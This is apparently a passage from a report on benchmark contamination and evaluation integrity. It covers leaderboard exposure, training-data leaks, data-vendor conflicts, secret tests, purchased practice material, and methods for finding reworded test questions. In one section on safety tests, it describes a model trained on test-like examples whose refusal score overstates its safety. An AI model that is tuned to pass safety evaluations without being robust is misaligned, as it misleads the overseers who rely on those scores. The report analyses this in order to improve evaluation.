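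*The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 study by Singh and colleagues, found that the leading companies' closed models appeared in more contests and stayed on the site longer than models whose weights anyone can download. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, summarizes the study as finding that this unequal exposure distorted the ratings and helped those companies stay at the top of the rankings. Each contest sends a real user's question to the developer's computers, so a developer whose models appear more often can collect more questions of the kind that will decide its next rating.

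Developers could also test models on the site privately. Meta reportedly tried 27 versions of Llama 4 and published only the strongest. Choosing the highest of 27 ratings raises the published figure even if all the versions are equally good, because some ratings will be too high by chance. If each rating had a standard error of 10 points, the highest would be about 20 points above the true value on average. Some of the advantage may be real, since the versions differ and the developer may release the best one. Rating the chosen version only on new votes would remove the part due to chance.

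The site publishes its rules and a large amount of voting data, which makes it easier for outsiders to look for such problems. Showing strong new models often is also reasonable, because users want to try them and a new rating needs many votes. But two developers can follow the same public rules and still get very different amounts of practice.

### Cursor's own code in Grok 4.5

In July 2026 SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4.5. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it was the company's first model since acquiring Cursor, which makes a programming tool. Cursor has its own benchmark, CursorBench, which Epoch AI describes as an internal test with deliberately ambiguous tasks from real sessions in Cursor's program, such as finding a bug or changing code across several files. SpaceXAI therefore owned the company behind CursorBench when it released Grok 4.5.

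Cursor and SpaceXAI trained Grok 4.5 together. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* says in a footnote that the model has an advantage on CursorBench because an earlier snapshot of Cursor's code "was accidentally included in training". Cursor did not know how large the effect was. It left the CursorBench score out of the announcement, removed the code from the data for future models and began a larger update of the test. But Cursor's product page for the model listed CursorBench among its results, so anyone who read only that page would not have known about the problem.

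This overlap is documented because the company that made the mistake reported it. An outsider would have had little chance of finding it, since both Cursor's code and the Grok training data are private. Cursor did not say that any test task was in the data. But if some of the tasks involve Cursor's own code, as the footnote implies, a model that has learned how the files fit together will need less effort to navigate them.

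Removing the snapshot does not make the comparison fair to all models. Grok 4.5 was also deliberately trained on trillions of tokens (fragments of text) of Cursor data, which records how users and AI agents work with code. CursorBench tasks come from the same kind of sessions. Even so, the owner's model does not always score highest. In Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7*, which uses a newer version of the benchmark, Grok 4.7 scores 46.3%, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol at 41.7% but behind Anthropic's Fable 5.1 at 51.8%.

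Epoch's benchmark website takes its CursorBench figures from Cursor's public leaderboard. An evaluator who finds a score on an independent site should therefore check who ran the test.

### When a data vendor runs the secret test

Many evaluators have responded to leaks by keeping questions secret. Truong and colleagues support this with an economic argument, treating testing as a game in which the tester moves first and the developer then decides where to put its effort. If the developer knows exactly what will earn points, it can work on that alone. In one model they review, the tester announces two possible ways of weighting the results and will choose between them at random. A developer that dislikes risk then has to work on everything that might count. This result depends on the model's assumptions, including that the developer knows its own strengths better than the tester does.

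Keeping test questions secret helps only if whoever holds them has no reason to favour any developer. Scale AI, which sells training data, also ranks developers' models in its SEAL leaderboards, using unpublished questions written and reviewed by experts. It takes some security precautions, such as excluding models that may already have received the questions. But Truong and colleagues point out that its test tasks may follow the same patterns as the data it supplies to clients, which would give those clients' models an advantage.

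*Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2025) examines this conflict of interest in general and identifies two concerns. The first is financial, because the companies that a vendor ranks are also its customers. A vendor may hesitate to publish a bad result for a large client, and a good result for that client also advertises the vendor's data. The second applies even to an honest vendor. Its experts have their own idea of a good answer, such as a long one with every step written out. They write training examples in that style for one developer, whose model learns it. If the vendor's experts then grade several models, they will tend to prefer the model that writes as they do.

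Neither source measures the size of this bias. It should be smallest on questions with a single checkable answer, where taste hardly matters, and largest where an expert or a rubric judges the quality of an essay or a report. To estimate it, an evaluator could have experts with no connection to the vendor grade a sample of the same answers without knowing which model wrote them. If the models from the vendor's clients rank lower under the new grades, the original grades probably reflected the vendor's style.

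### Who can read the questions during a test

Truong and colleagues compare AI tests with the SAT, the US college admission test, whose questions are also secret. A student can take away only what they remember of the questions, but an AI company may keep everything, because most outside evaluators reach a commercial model through an API, a connection that sends each question in full to the company's computers. If the company records the question, it could end up in later training data, perhaps by accident. The evaluator keeps the answer key, but the company can have experts or a stronger model work out the answers.

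FrontierMath is also exposed to this risk. After trouble with the API, Epoch ran its Tier 4 test of GPT-5.2 Pro by hand on the ChatGPT website. Epoch therefore entered the 20 problems that OpenAI had never received under the contract into OpenAI's own product before testing GPT-5.4 Pro on them. Nothing indicates that OpenAI kept or used them. But a secret question becomes less secret after its first use, so an evaluator should record which companies have received each question and when.

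Sometimes the evaluator can avoid sending questions to the developer. In NIST's long-running face recognition tests, companies submit their software to the agency, which runs it on images the companies never see. Developers of the leading language models rarely hand over a copy, but if a model's weights are public, the evaluator can run it on computers the developer doesn't control. Epoch tested DeepSeek-V3.2 through another hosting company, Fireworks, for data security. The model had performed equally well there on public benchmarks, but Fireworks' service failed so often that Epoch used a random sample of 100 problems, which widened the margin of error. For closed models, the evaluator has to rely on a contract with the developer about what the developer may record.

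### Terms for the people who write the questions

An evaluator who commissions a new test has more control over the writers than over the developer. The problems at Epoch and Scale suggest several terms for the writers' contracts:

- The evaluator owns every question, answer and scoring guide, including rejected drafts. A rejected question can still be close to one that stayed in the test.
- The writer declares any work for data vendors or AI developers over, say, the past two years, and reports new work until the evaluator retires the test. A writer who may not name a client can at least say that there is one and give the subject.
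- The writer does not sell or reuse the questions in any form, including reworded, translated or renumbered versions.
- For a fixed period, the writer does not produce training material on the same narrow topic and in the same format.
- The writer does not paste drafts into a public chatbot to see whether it can solve them. The evaluator runs that check under agreed conditions.
- The evaluator tells the writer in advance who is paying and which companies will see the work.

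The last term protects the writers, some of whom may not want to help a particular company. It also protects the test, because writers who know the arrangement are better able to notice when someone breaks it.

The ban on related work will probably be the hardest to obtain. Few people can write research-level questions in a given field, vendors pay them well, and a specialist may refuse to give up a year of vendor work for a small contract. A shorter ban on a narrower topic is more realistic. Alternatively, the evaluator can spread the questions over many writers and record who wrote each one. If a writer later turns out to have worked for a vendor, the evaluator can recalculate the scores without that person's questions.

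An evaluator should have the right to name the funder from the first day, and a written agreement that the funder will not train on the questions or use them to choose between versions of a model. If the funder is a developer, the simplest protection is to give it only the results.

### What secrecy costs

Restricting access to a benchmark reduces the number of people who can find its mistakes. In June 2026 Epoch released a new version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. OpenAI was the only AI company with access to the problems, so other developers could not have checked the questions their models had apparently failed. The errors affected every model's score and may have distorted the published figures more than any contamination.

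Mistakes can go unnoticed even in published problems. One of FrontierMath's public sample problems contained an error that Epoch corrected only in January 2026. The answer key was wrong for the problem as stated, and several models had been answering it correctly.

Truong and colleagues propose keeping the questions private while publishing the design of the test: what it is meant to measure, how its makers chose and checked the questions, and the evidence that the scores mean what they should. The College Board does this for the SAT, and the evidence it publishes includes studies of how well scores predict college grades. Some researchers object that any hidden part can conceal bias and gives an advantage to those with access. They would rather publish everything and keep adding new questions. Publishing the design also gives a vendor a fairly good specification for practice material.

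Two further measures would restore some of the lost scrutiny. The evaluator can let a few outside experts who have no developer or vendor as a client read the whole test and report how many questions are faulty. It can also publish old questions once it has replaced them, so that anyone can check the earlier scores. Replacing questions costs money, and a new set of research-level problems may take months to write.

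## Judging whether bought practice material makes a score misleading

Suppose an evaluator's chemistry questions are new and secret, but the developer has bought several thousand questions in the same style and trained its model on them. The developer could argue that students also prepare with practice questions, and nobody says that a student who learned chemistry that way doesn't know it. If the bought questions taught the model to do chemistry, the ability is real and the score is accurate.

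Programming gives this defence some support. In TMTPost's interview, Yiyou Sun attributes the rapid progress of AI programming to its many benchmarks, which are easy to score and which developers competed to top. He hopes his own benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, will have the same effect in other professions. Yunzhong He says useful data always has something in common with a test of the same ability, which also supports the defence, but he adds that the industry still has to find a balance between such data and near-copies of the test. If he is right, an evaluator cannot treat a resemblance between training data and a test as a fault in itself, because even the models best trained for a job would fail that standard.

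Spiesberger and colleagues discuss a broader version of the defence as a fundamental objection to their own work. The objection is that developers may not need models that can handle unfamiliar tasks if they can include every common task in the training data. They accept this as a valid aim, but reply that people who pursue it should openly say they have dropped the usual separation between training and test data. They add that covering the common tasks may still not amount to handling new ones.

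### The argument that hidden purchases weaken a score

Practice can produce real ability, but an evaluator needs to know whether it did so in a particular model. The argument for concern has four premises:

1. The evaluator wants to say something about tasks beyond the ones in the test.
2. Practice on test-like material can raise the test score by more than it raises performance on those other tasks.
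3. The size of the difference depends on what the developer bought and how it trained the model.
4. The evaluator does not know these things and cannot work them out from the score.

If all four are true, the evaluator does not know how far the score applies beyond the test. It doesn't follow that the model lacks the ability or that the developer did anything wrong.

The evaluator may need to look beyond the test, depending on the claim the score is meant to support. A law firm may want a model only to sort contracts into the same ten categories every day. If the test is a random sample of that work, practice on similar contracts is good preparation. Most published evaluations support wider claims, since people don't need a model to answer questions whose answers are already known.

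There is good evidence that practice can raise scores on the practised test more than on other tasks. *SEAL* (2026) reports that ordinary reinforcement learning on one tool-use benchmark changed average scores in other tool-use domains by only about one point. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026), models that practised in one simulated environment usually improved in others too. However, practice in BabyAI, a simple grid world, cut one model's score in WebShop, a simulated online shop, from 28.59 to 10.25. In preliminary experiments reported in *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026), scores in unfamiliar environments fell as scores in the practised ones rose.

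The training method matters as well as the material. *SEAL* also tested a method that targets general kinds of mistake, such as changing a record without checking it first. With the same 400 examples, this method produced gains in the other domains 2.2 to 4.3 times as large as those from ordinary training, though the comparison rests on one run per method. The purchase contract would therefore not show how much the model had learned.

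The evaluator's ignorance is the easiest premise to remove, and the evaluator may not need to see any contract to do it. If a model does equally well on new problems that use a different format and were written by people with no link to the vendor, it has the wider ability, however it got it. But an evaluator who doesn't know what the developer bought may choose a second test that resembles the purchased material.

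### From the same question to the same field

Suppose a school mathematics test includes this question: "A pipe adds 12 litres a minute to a tank, and a leak drains 3 litres a minute. How long does the tank take to collect 450 litres?" The answer is 50 minutes. The table lists what a developer might have bought before the test, starting with the material closest to this question and ending with the most distant, assuming the purchase covered most of the test in the same way.

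| Bought material | Example | Claim that a high score still supports | Evidence for a wider claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same item | The tank question, word for word | "Solves these items", perhaps from memory | New questions that need the same steps |
| A reworded item | A reservoir with the same inflow, leak and volume | "Solves these items", even in other words | New questions with different values and steps |
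| The same template with new values | A tank that gains 20 litres, loses 5 and must collect 600 | "Solves problems with this pattern" | Problems that break the pattern |
| The same task type | Other short word problems with one numerical answer | "Solves this kind of task" | Longer problems, proofs and other formats |
| The same field | A textbook chapter on rates of change | "Solves this kind of task", with less reason for doubt | Real work that uses the mathematics |

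Suppose a practice problem asks how long it takes to fill a 450-litre tank when water enters at 12 litres a minute and leaks out at 3. A model that has learned only the template subtracts 3 from 12 and divides 450 by the result, which gives the correct answer of 50 minutes. If the evaluator changes the problem so that the leak starts after 15 minutes, the template still gives 50. The correct answer is now 45, because the tank holds 180 litres when the leak starts and the remaining 270 take 30 minutes at 9 litres a minute. A model that answers 45, and does as well on other changes of this kind, has learned more than the template. To show that it can do an engineer's job, the evaluator would also have to give it a long problem that doesn't specify which quantities matter.

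Xu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *DCR*, tested part of this scale by adding different kinds of text to the training of small models. On GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics, their smallest Qwen2.5 model started at 15.6%. Text on the same subject left it at 15.7%, and text about the benchmark raised it to 15.9%. The test questions raised it to 30.3%, or 31.2% with the answers. But in sentiment analysis, where the model decides whether a text is positive or negative, text on the same subject was enough to raise another small model from 28.7% to 38.0%, and the test items raised it above 90%. Material less closely related to the test therefore carries less risk, but how much less depends on the task.

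The order in the table isn't a strict ranking of harm either. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained a model on reworded programming exercises, its score on a second programming benchmark also rose, from 55.3% to 67.0%. At the other end of the table, a developer can choose ordinary material with the test in mind. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes software that compares documents with benchmark questions and keeps the most similar tenth of the text. A developer could filter a bought archive the same way without ordering any exercises.

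Angulo and colleagues classify contamination differently, by the safeguard that each type defeats. Their taxonomy, from August 2026, has five types:

- **Direct:** the question itself enters the training data, in any wording. Keeping the test secret prevents this.
- **Derivative:** the training data contains the document behind the question, such as a published medical case. Secrecy doesn't help, so the test's writer must check where the material came from or write questions that combine several sources.
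- **Temporal:** the model trained after the event that it is supposed to predict. The test has to use events whose outcome was still unknown when training ended.
- **Distributional:** the question is new, but its pattern is familiar. The evaluator has to vary names, numbers or irrelevant details and see whether the score changes.
- **Acquired:** the model finds the answer during the test, for example on the web. The evaluator has to isolate the model and read the record of what it did.

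Purchases can cause the first four types of contamination. A bought set of reworded test questions counts as direct contamination, because keeping the test secret would have prevented it. Practice questions built on the same template count as distributional contamination. For this type, Angulo and colleagues want evaluators to choose the variations before scoring and to publish both results. They treat a difference larger than chance as evidence of contamination, but not proof. Only 8% of the documents in their audit fully reported such a check.

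Changing the names and numbers in test problems can miss a misleading score. A model that has practised on thousands of short word problems of every pattern will probably pass this check, but may still fail at longer work.

### Giving every model the same practice

An evaluator can try to remove the advantage of practice from a comparison by giving every model the same practice. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, did this with 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They compared models trained before and after November 2023, because around then developers' technical reports began to mention practices such as mixing question-and-answer data into pre-training.

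Newer models usually have more computing power behind them, so the comparison had to allow for that. The researchers fitted this equation to the scores:

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + ε

Here A is a model's accuracy, C is the computing power used in pre-training, and c is the point where scores begin to rise above guessing. The term r is the score from guessing, α is the rate at which accuracy rises with computing power, and ε is the part the equation doesn't explain. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so θ is the average lead of newer models over older ones with the same computing power. This lead was about 7 percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and 19 points on GSM8K.

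Every model then received the same practice before a second test. For MMLU this was about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and the newer models' remaining lead was small and not statistically significant. Models also changed places in the GSM8K rankings, moving by 7.7 places on average and by 21 in one case.

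Two further experiments support the explanation that newer models had practised more. In the first, the researchers gave practice only to copies of the older models, and the copies gained a similar lead over the originals. The lead disappeared when both groups received the practice. The second experiment changed the format of the test questions. ARC Challenge and HellaSwag normally compare the probabilities a model assigns to each possible answer, without listing the options in the question. Newer models had no significant lead in that format, but they had a large one when the same questions were presented as multiple choice. On MMLU, the lead disappeared when the researchers removed the multiple-choice format. The newer models were apparently better at answering multiple-choice questions, but didn't necessarily know more.

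The GSM8K result is harder to interpret. Training on six hundred thousand problems can teach a model a lot of school mathematics, so the older models may have caught up by learning mathematics the newer ones already knew. In that case, practice explains the newer models' lead, but their ability is still real. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare such training to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organizers didn't ban altitude training afterwards, and other athletes took it up.

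The comparison is of limited use for undisclosed purchases because, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues acknowledge, an evaluator may be unable to correct for practice on proprietary data. An evaluator cannot give every model a question set that only one developer owns, and general practice would probably not cancel the benefit of having seen near-copies of the test. With a closed model, the evaluator also cannot provide any training without the developer's cooperation.

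Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) later applied the method to 61 models and 24 benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, to measure how well pairs of benchmarks agreed on the ranking of models. Giving every model the same practice raised the average tau from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, this means that two benchmarks agreed on which of two models was better about 88% of the time, up from 76%. The researchers call the result a ranking of potential. This ranking suits a company that plans to train the model further, but a company that will use the model as delivered still needs the ordinary score.

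The original method needs suitable practice data, which many tests lack. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, worked around this in two steps. They first trained the model on a single question with a known answer to teach it the format. The model then answered each test question many times, and training rewarded its most frequent answer, so the rest of the answer key was not used in training. To check that this did not merely fit the model to the test, they trained on half of one benchmark's questions and found almost the same accuracy on the other half.

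In published results, further-trained versions of a mathematics model beat the base model by an average of 27 points. After the two steps, that lead almost disappeared. The published scores came from other papers, so differences in test settings may explain some of the original gap. One version, trained on the output of the stronger model DeepSeek-R1, kept its lead, which suggests that equal practice can leave a real difference in place. The method doesn't suit programming tests, where the most common answer is a poor guide to the correct one.

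### An office-task example

*EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-support task in a simulated company, where a model has to find every order for a product in November using a search tool that shows at most ten results at a time. GPT-5.2 received exactly ten orders, going back only to 18 November, and reported them as the complete list. A model that practises in this simulated company could learn to ask for the next page. It might have learned that a full page usually means there are more results, or only that this tool stops at ten. An evaluator could find out which by testing the model on other software with a limit of 25.

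Mehta and colleagues work for the data vendor Surge AI, which built a simulated shop with more than 2,500 records and 23 tools as a training environment. They trained GLM 4.6, a large Chinese model, on 1,000 tasks from this environment, and its success rate on 150 other tasks from the same environment rose from 25.4% to 36.8%. Its scores also rose on outside tests, from 68.7% to 76.1% on a benchmark of retail customer service and from 18.8% to 25.6% on Toolathlon, a set of 108 long tasks in 32 programs. The Toolathlon tasks include grading coursework and managing servers, so at least part of what the model learned was useful well beyond retail.

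GLM 4.6 still compared better with other models in the environment where it had practised. On the 150 tasks there, it overtook Claude Opus 4.5 and drew level with GPT-5.1, but on Toolathlon it placed only between the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4. An evaluator who saw only the result on the 150 tasks, without knowing about the practice, would have overestimated the model's general standing. That result is evidence that GLM 4.6 can do this kind of support task in this company's software, while the other tests support a more modest claim about office software in general.

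Surge AI has an interest in showing that its product teaches general skills. The experiment used one model and no rival environment, so it can't show whether the realistic design produced the transfer or whether any practice with tools would have helped. The claim that the model "can do this job" would need a different kind of evidence, such as several weeks of real customer requests in unfamiliar software, with support managers judging the results. The model would also need to be more consistent, since few employers would accept its Toolathlon record from an employee. After training, it solved 19 of the 108 tasks on all three attempts, up from 10 before.

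### Which way the error goes in safety tests

In a safety evaluation, a score raised by practice may cause needless alarm or false reassurance, depending on what the test measures. Suppose a developer buys thousands of exercises in finding software flaws, and a model trained on them does well on a test of similar exercises but fails on real programs. The score overstates the danger, and the developer or a government may restrict the model unnecessarily.

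But the exercises may really have taught the model to find flaws, in which case an evaluator who discounts the score because of the purchase could dismiss a real danger. It is safer to treat the ability as real until tests on unfamiliar programs show otherwise, even though this will sometimes delay a harmless model.

Refusal tests call for the opposite presumption. Suppose a model practises on bought examples, then refuses 196 of 200 similarly worded harmful requests in a test. If the evaluator hides the same requests inside longer programming jobs, the model might refuse only 120, so the original score of 98% would overstate its safety. An evaluator who suspects this kind of practice should not rely on the score until the model has also refused requests in unfamiliar forms.

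A purchase can also matter when every published score is accurate. A developer might buy laboratory procedures from biologists while the outside evaluator tests only hacking. The model's new biological ability would then go unmeasured. If the developer listed the subjects its purchases covered, the evaluator would know which subjects to test, even without seeing any of the questions.

Too little practice can also make a score misleading. Wang and Heckel tested small models on medical diagnosis in a format the models did not know. Gemma-3-1B scored 21.9%, worse than guessing, but reached 42.3% after practice with one solved case and the unlabelled test cases. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that practice also lowers the amount of computation at which an ability appears. Older models began to beat guessing on MMLU at about 10²² operations of pre-training, but after 64,000 practice examples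 they did so at about 6 × 10²⁰, roughly a seventeenth as much. If dangerous abilities follow the same pattern, a model that fails an ordinary test might need only a modest purchase of training data to pass it.

Evaluators who report that a model cannot do something dangerous need to state how hard they tried to make it do so, including the software, computing power and number of attempts they used. Angulo and colleagues argue that without these details, a failure may reflect the limits of the test set-up rather than the model. Only 13% of the documents in their audit reported these details in full.

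## Searching training data for reworded test questions

An evaluator who can read a developer's training data can search it for test questions. Software easily finds exact copies, but reworded, translated or renumbered versions, known as paraphrase-level contamination, are much harder to find. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang et al., 2023) showed that the usual searches miss these versions and proposed a better method, which later researchers have adapted.

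A thorough search has three steps. Software looks for shared sequences of words, then for texts with similar meanings, and finally a language model compares the most similar pairs. A developer can run this search before training and remove the matches, which is decontamination. An evaluator with access to the data can run it afterwards to find out which scores to trust. (Without access, the evaluator has to look for signs of exposure in the model's answers.)

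Anyone running a search must first list the tests and choose which text to compare. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3 evaluation datasets*, a public list for cleaning a model's post-training data, names the part of each test to use, such as the "Question" column of the science benchmark GPQA Diamond. Leaving out the answer options avoids some false matches. Yang and colleagues cite two algebra questions about different theorems that share the options "True, True", "False, False", "True, False" and "False, True".

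### Matching sequences of words

Suppose a chemistry benchmark contains this question:

> A chemist dissolves 5.85 grams of sodium chloride in water and adds more water until the solution has a volume of 500 millilitres. What is its concentration in moles per litre?

The answer is 0.2, because 5.85 grams is a tenth of a mole and the volume is half a litre. The developer has bought a question set that includes this version:

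> A chemist dissolves 5.85 g of sodium chloride in water, then tops the solution up to 500 ml. What is its concentration in moles per litre?

The most common search breaks the test question and the training text into overlapping runs of consecutive words, called n-grams, and looks for runs that appear in both. OpenAI used runs of 13 words for GPT-3 and runs of 50 characters for GPT-4. The test question has 31 words, so it has 19 runs of 13, none of which appears in the bought version. The longest run the two versions share is the last eight words, which is shorter than 50 characters, so the GPT-4 search would also miss the match.

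A search for eight-word runs would find the bought version, but it would also match every different problem with the same ending, such as "It takes 20 millilitres of 0.1-molar sodium hydroxide to neutralize 25 millilitres of an acid. What is its concentration in moles per litre?" A chemistry question set could contain hundreds of these.

A 13-word search can find a version with changed numbers even though it misses the reworded one with the same answer. If the vendor keeps the original wording but writes 11.7 grams and 250 millilitres, the answer becomes 0.8, but the 17 words between the two numbers stay the same, so the search finds this version. If the names change too, the search may miss it as well. In GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark, Yang and colleagues found a test question about the ages of Emil, his father and his brother, and a similar training question about Diane, Alex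 and Allison. The two questions have the same structure but share no run longer than eight words.

Word matching remains common because it takes relatively little computing power. Xu and colleagues point out that training collections often exceed a trillion tokens, and that a more elaborate search uses a lot of computing power without making the model much better. Developers also save effort by searching only part of the data. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on the open model of that name, describes software that checks word sequences at regular intervals in each document. The team tuned the software's scoring by reading examples, to balance missed copies against false alarms. They concentrated on midtraining, a stage between the bulk of pre-training and post-training, because earlier research suggested that models memorize most strongly near the end of training. But Spiesberger and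 colleagues found the exact ZebraLogic copies in the reinforcement learning data, which the model trained on after midtraining.

A purchased set of a few thousand questions is tiny compared with a web collection, so expense is a weaker reason not to search it, and a developer can run all three steps on every delivery. The developer should also search the final training files, since its own staff may have reworded the questions after buying them.

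### Comparing meanings

The second step uses embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of how close two lists a and b are is cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Cosine similarity compares two lists of numbers by multiplying the matching numbers, adding the results, and dividing by the product of the lists' lengths. A list's length here is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have length 5, so their similarity is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5), or 0.96. Identical lists score 1 and unrelated ones score close to 0. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers.

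The table compares the chemistry question with four others. The similarities are invented but plausible for an embedding model that handles several languages.

| Question in the bought set | Longest shared run of words | Similarity | Is it the same problem? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reworded version | 8 | 0.92 | Yes |
| A German translation | 1 | 0.86 | Yes |
| The original wording with new numbers | 17 | 0.97 | Same method, different answer |
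| The acid question | 8 | 0.78 | No |

A threshold of 0.8 would pass the first three questions on to the next step and drop the fourth, but it may not suit another subject. In Yang and colleagues' tests on MMLU, a benchmark with questions from 57 subjects, 0.8 worked reasonably well for abstract algebra but missed reworded sociology questions. At 0.4, the search returned many unrelated algebra questions, because algebra questions tend to resemble each other.

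An alternative is to take a fixed number of the closest matches for each test question, however similar they are. Taking more matches can reveal duplicates for many more questions. When Spiesberger and colleagues searched Olmo 3's data for problems from the programming site CodeForces, the closest match was a duplicate for only 28.4% of the problems, but at least one of the closest 100 matches was a duplicate for 75.9%.

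The embedding model also needs testing. Yang and colleagues compared search methods by their F1 score, which combines the share of true matches a method finds with the share of its reported matches that are correct. A perfect method scores 1, and random guessing scored 0.5 in this test. A search for ten-word runs scored 0 on every set of reworded or translated questions. One embedding model scored 0.985 on reworded algebra questions but only 0.179 when the questions were in Chinese. A multilingual model handled Chinese well but scored only 0.111 on English rewordings of US history questions. Combining candidates from two embedding models would reduce the risk of such gaps.

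### Asking a language model to compare pairs

In the third step, a language model reads each candidate pair and judges whether the two questions are equivalent. It should accept the reworded chemistry question and the translation, and reject the acid question, which needs a different calculation. With GPT-4 as the judge, Yang and colleagues' method scored between 0.94 and 0.99 on reworded and translated MMLU questions, and at least 0.97 on reworded programming tasks, including translations from Python into C and JavaScript. However, the test used random pairs as its unrelated examples, and these are usually much easier to reject than the acid question.

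Spiesberger and colleagues checked their judge, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, against human labels for 190 pairs. It identified at least 96% of the pairs that people had labelled equivalent or exact. When one task was only part of the other, it missed 30.4% of the CodeForces pairs and 16.5% of the pairs from MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises. It also wrongly marked up to 5.5% of the non-duplicate pairs as duplicates.

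The search may give the judge 100 candidates for every test question. With a false alarm rate of 5%, the judge would accept about five of them even if none were real duplicates, so nearly every test question would appear to have a duplicate. Spiesberger and colleagues therefore had a stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro, recheck the pairs that the first judge accepted.

The judge also needs a definition of a duplicate. Spiesberger and colleagues count a training problem if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test question, which includes some problems that are more general than the test question. Yang and colleagues leave open whether a change of numbers alone should count, and the taxonomy by Angulo and colleagues puts new questions on an old template in a class of their own. An evaluator could have the judge label these cases separately, so that readers who prefer a narrower definition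 can recalculate the overlap. (Whether practice on the template teaches a real skill is a separate matter.)

Finally, the developer has to decide what to do with the matches. *Dolma* (2024), which presents a public training collection, describes training a small early OLMo model after removing any document with at least one paragraph marked as contaminated. This can discard a lot of harmless text when the document is a long web page. A bought question is a smaller unit, so the developer can delete it along with its worked solution and any translations.

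A developer usually loses one useful practice question to a false alarm, but an evaluator could falsely accuse a developer of training a model on the test. Someone who knows the subject should therefore read at least a sample of the matched pairs before the evaluator publishes a figure, and every pair if there are only a few dozen.

### What training on reworded questions does to scores

Yang and colleagues studied how much reworded test questions can help a model by training small models on rewritten tests that the usual searches would miss. A language model such as GPT-4 rewrote each question and tried again if software found overlap with the original.

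After training on reworded test questions, Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta, rose from 54.8% to 85.9% on MMLU and from 28.7% to 95.3% on GSM8K. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks, CodeLlama 13B rose from 36.0% to 81.1%, above GPT-4's 67.0%. Llama 2 13B also scored 80.9% on the English MMLU after training on a Chinese version. Training on HumanEval solutions translated into C helped CodeLlama 13B less, raising its score to 48.2%.

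These results show that rewording a question does not stop a model from learning the answer. They don't show how much a typical developer would gain, because these models trained specifically on the rewritten tests, for 16 passes in the case of MMLU. The models were also tested on the same questions in their original wording, so the scores don't measure performance on questions they had not seen in any form.

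Spiesberger and colleagues tested that by splitting three benchmarks in half. They trained Olmo 3 on exact copies or altered versions of one half (the seen questions), then tested it on both halves. The table shows the ZebraLogic result for simple rewording.

| Benchmark | Before training | After exact copies: seen / unseen | After altered versions: seen / unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (reasoning) | 66.0% | 87.9% / 87.3% | 86–88% / 86–88% |
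| MBPP (programming) | 46.4% | 63.0% / 48.8% | 55.1% / 53.6% |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 36.9% | 48.4% / 43.4% | 39.2% / 36.2% |

On MuSR, scores rose as much on the unseen questions as on the seen ones, and altered versions helped as much as exact copies. On MBPP, exact copies mainly helped with the seen questions, while altered versions helped with both halves. The seven-point gain on the unseen half could partly be due to chance, since each score has a standard error of about 3.4 points. Simple rewording made little difference on ZebraLogic, but the score fell to about 28% when the researchers also shuffled the puzzles and changed their subject matter. Olmo 3 had already trained on exact copies of about half of ZebraLogic, so it had already seen many of the "unseen" puzzles.

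The training answers came from Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model, and in further tests on MuSR, a better teacher produced larger gains. Some of the MuSR gain may therefore come from learning how Claude solves such problems, which would help explain why both halves improved equally.

The researchers also trained Olmo 3 on the non-duplicate texts in its own data that were most similar to the MuSR and MBPP questions. This barely changed the scores, which suggests that a developer can leave material on the same topic in the training data. The evidence is weaker for MuSR, because the closest texts had a similarity of only about 0.4. Close but different questions, such as the acid question, might have more effect.

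In the more realistic experiment, where altered MuSR questions made up 5% of the training data, the researchers based the number of altered versions per question on how many duplicates they had found in Olmo 3's data. They looked at the 0.1% of texts most similar to each MBPP exercise, and about 40% of these were duplicates. That is four in every 10,000 texts, so they gave each seen question four altered versions. Scores on the seen half were 13 to 17 points higher than for models trained on clean data, only slightly more than the gain on the unseen half.

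### How much overlap public datasets contain

Yang and colleagues also searched public training datasets for reworded test questions, using GPT-4 to judge matches. A 4-gigabyte sample of The Stack, a large collection of code, contained reworded versions of 31 of the 164 HumanEval tasks (18.9%). A 16-gigabyte sample of RedPajama, another collection, contained versions of 14 HumanEval tasks. MathInstruct, a set of mathematics exercises, contained versions of 769 of the 5,000 test questions in the MATH benchmark. For MMLU, the two datasets they checked contained reworded versions of only about 0.5% of the questions. In one match, the MMLU question was about the type of meat on a traditional Reuben sandwich, and the training example was "What is the meat in a reuben sandwich?"

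Such matches can arise without copying. CodeAlpaca, a set of 20,000 programming exercises generated by an OpenAI model, contained versions of 21 HumanEval tasks. One asks for a program that adds up the numbers from 1 to n, a standard beginner's exercise. A data vendor that drafts questions with a chatbot could unintentionally produce near-copies of a public test, even if it had promised not to copy.

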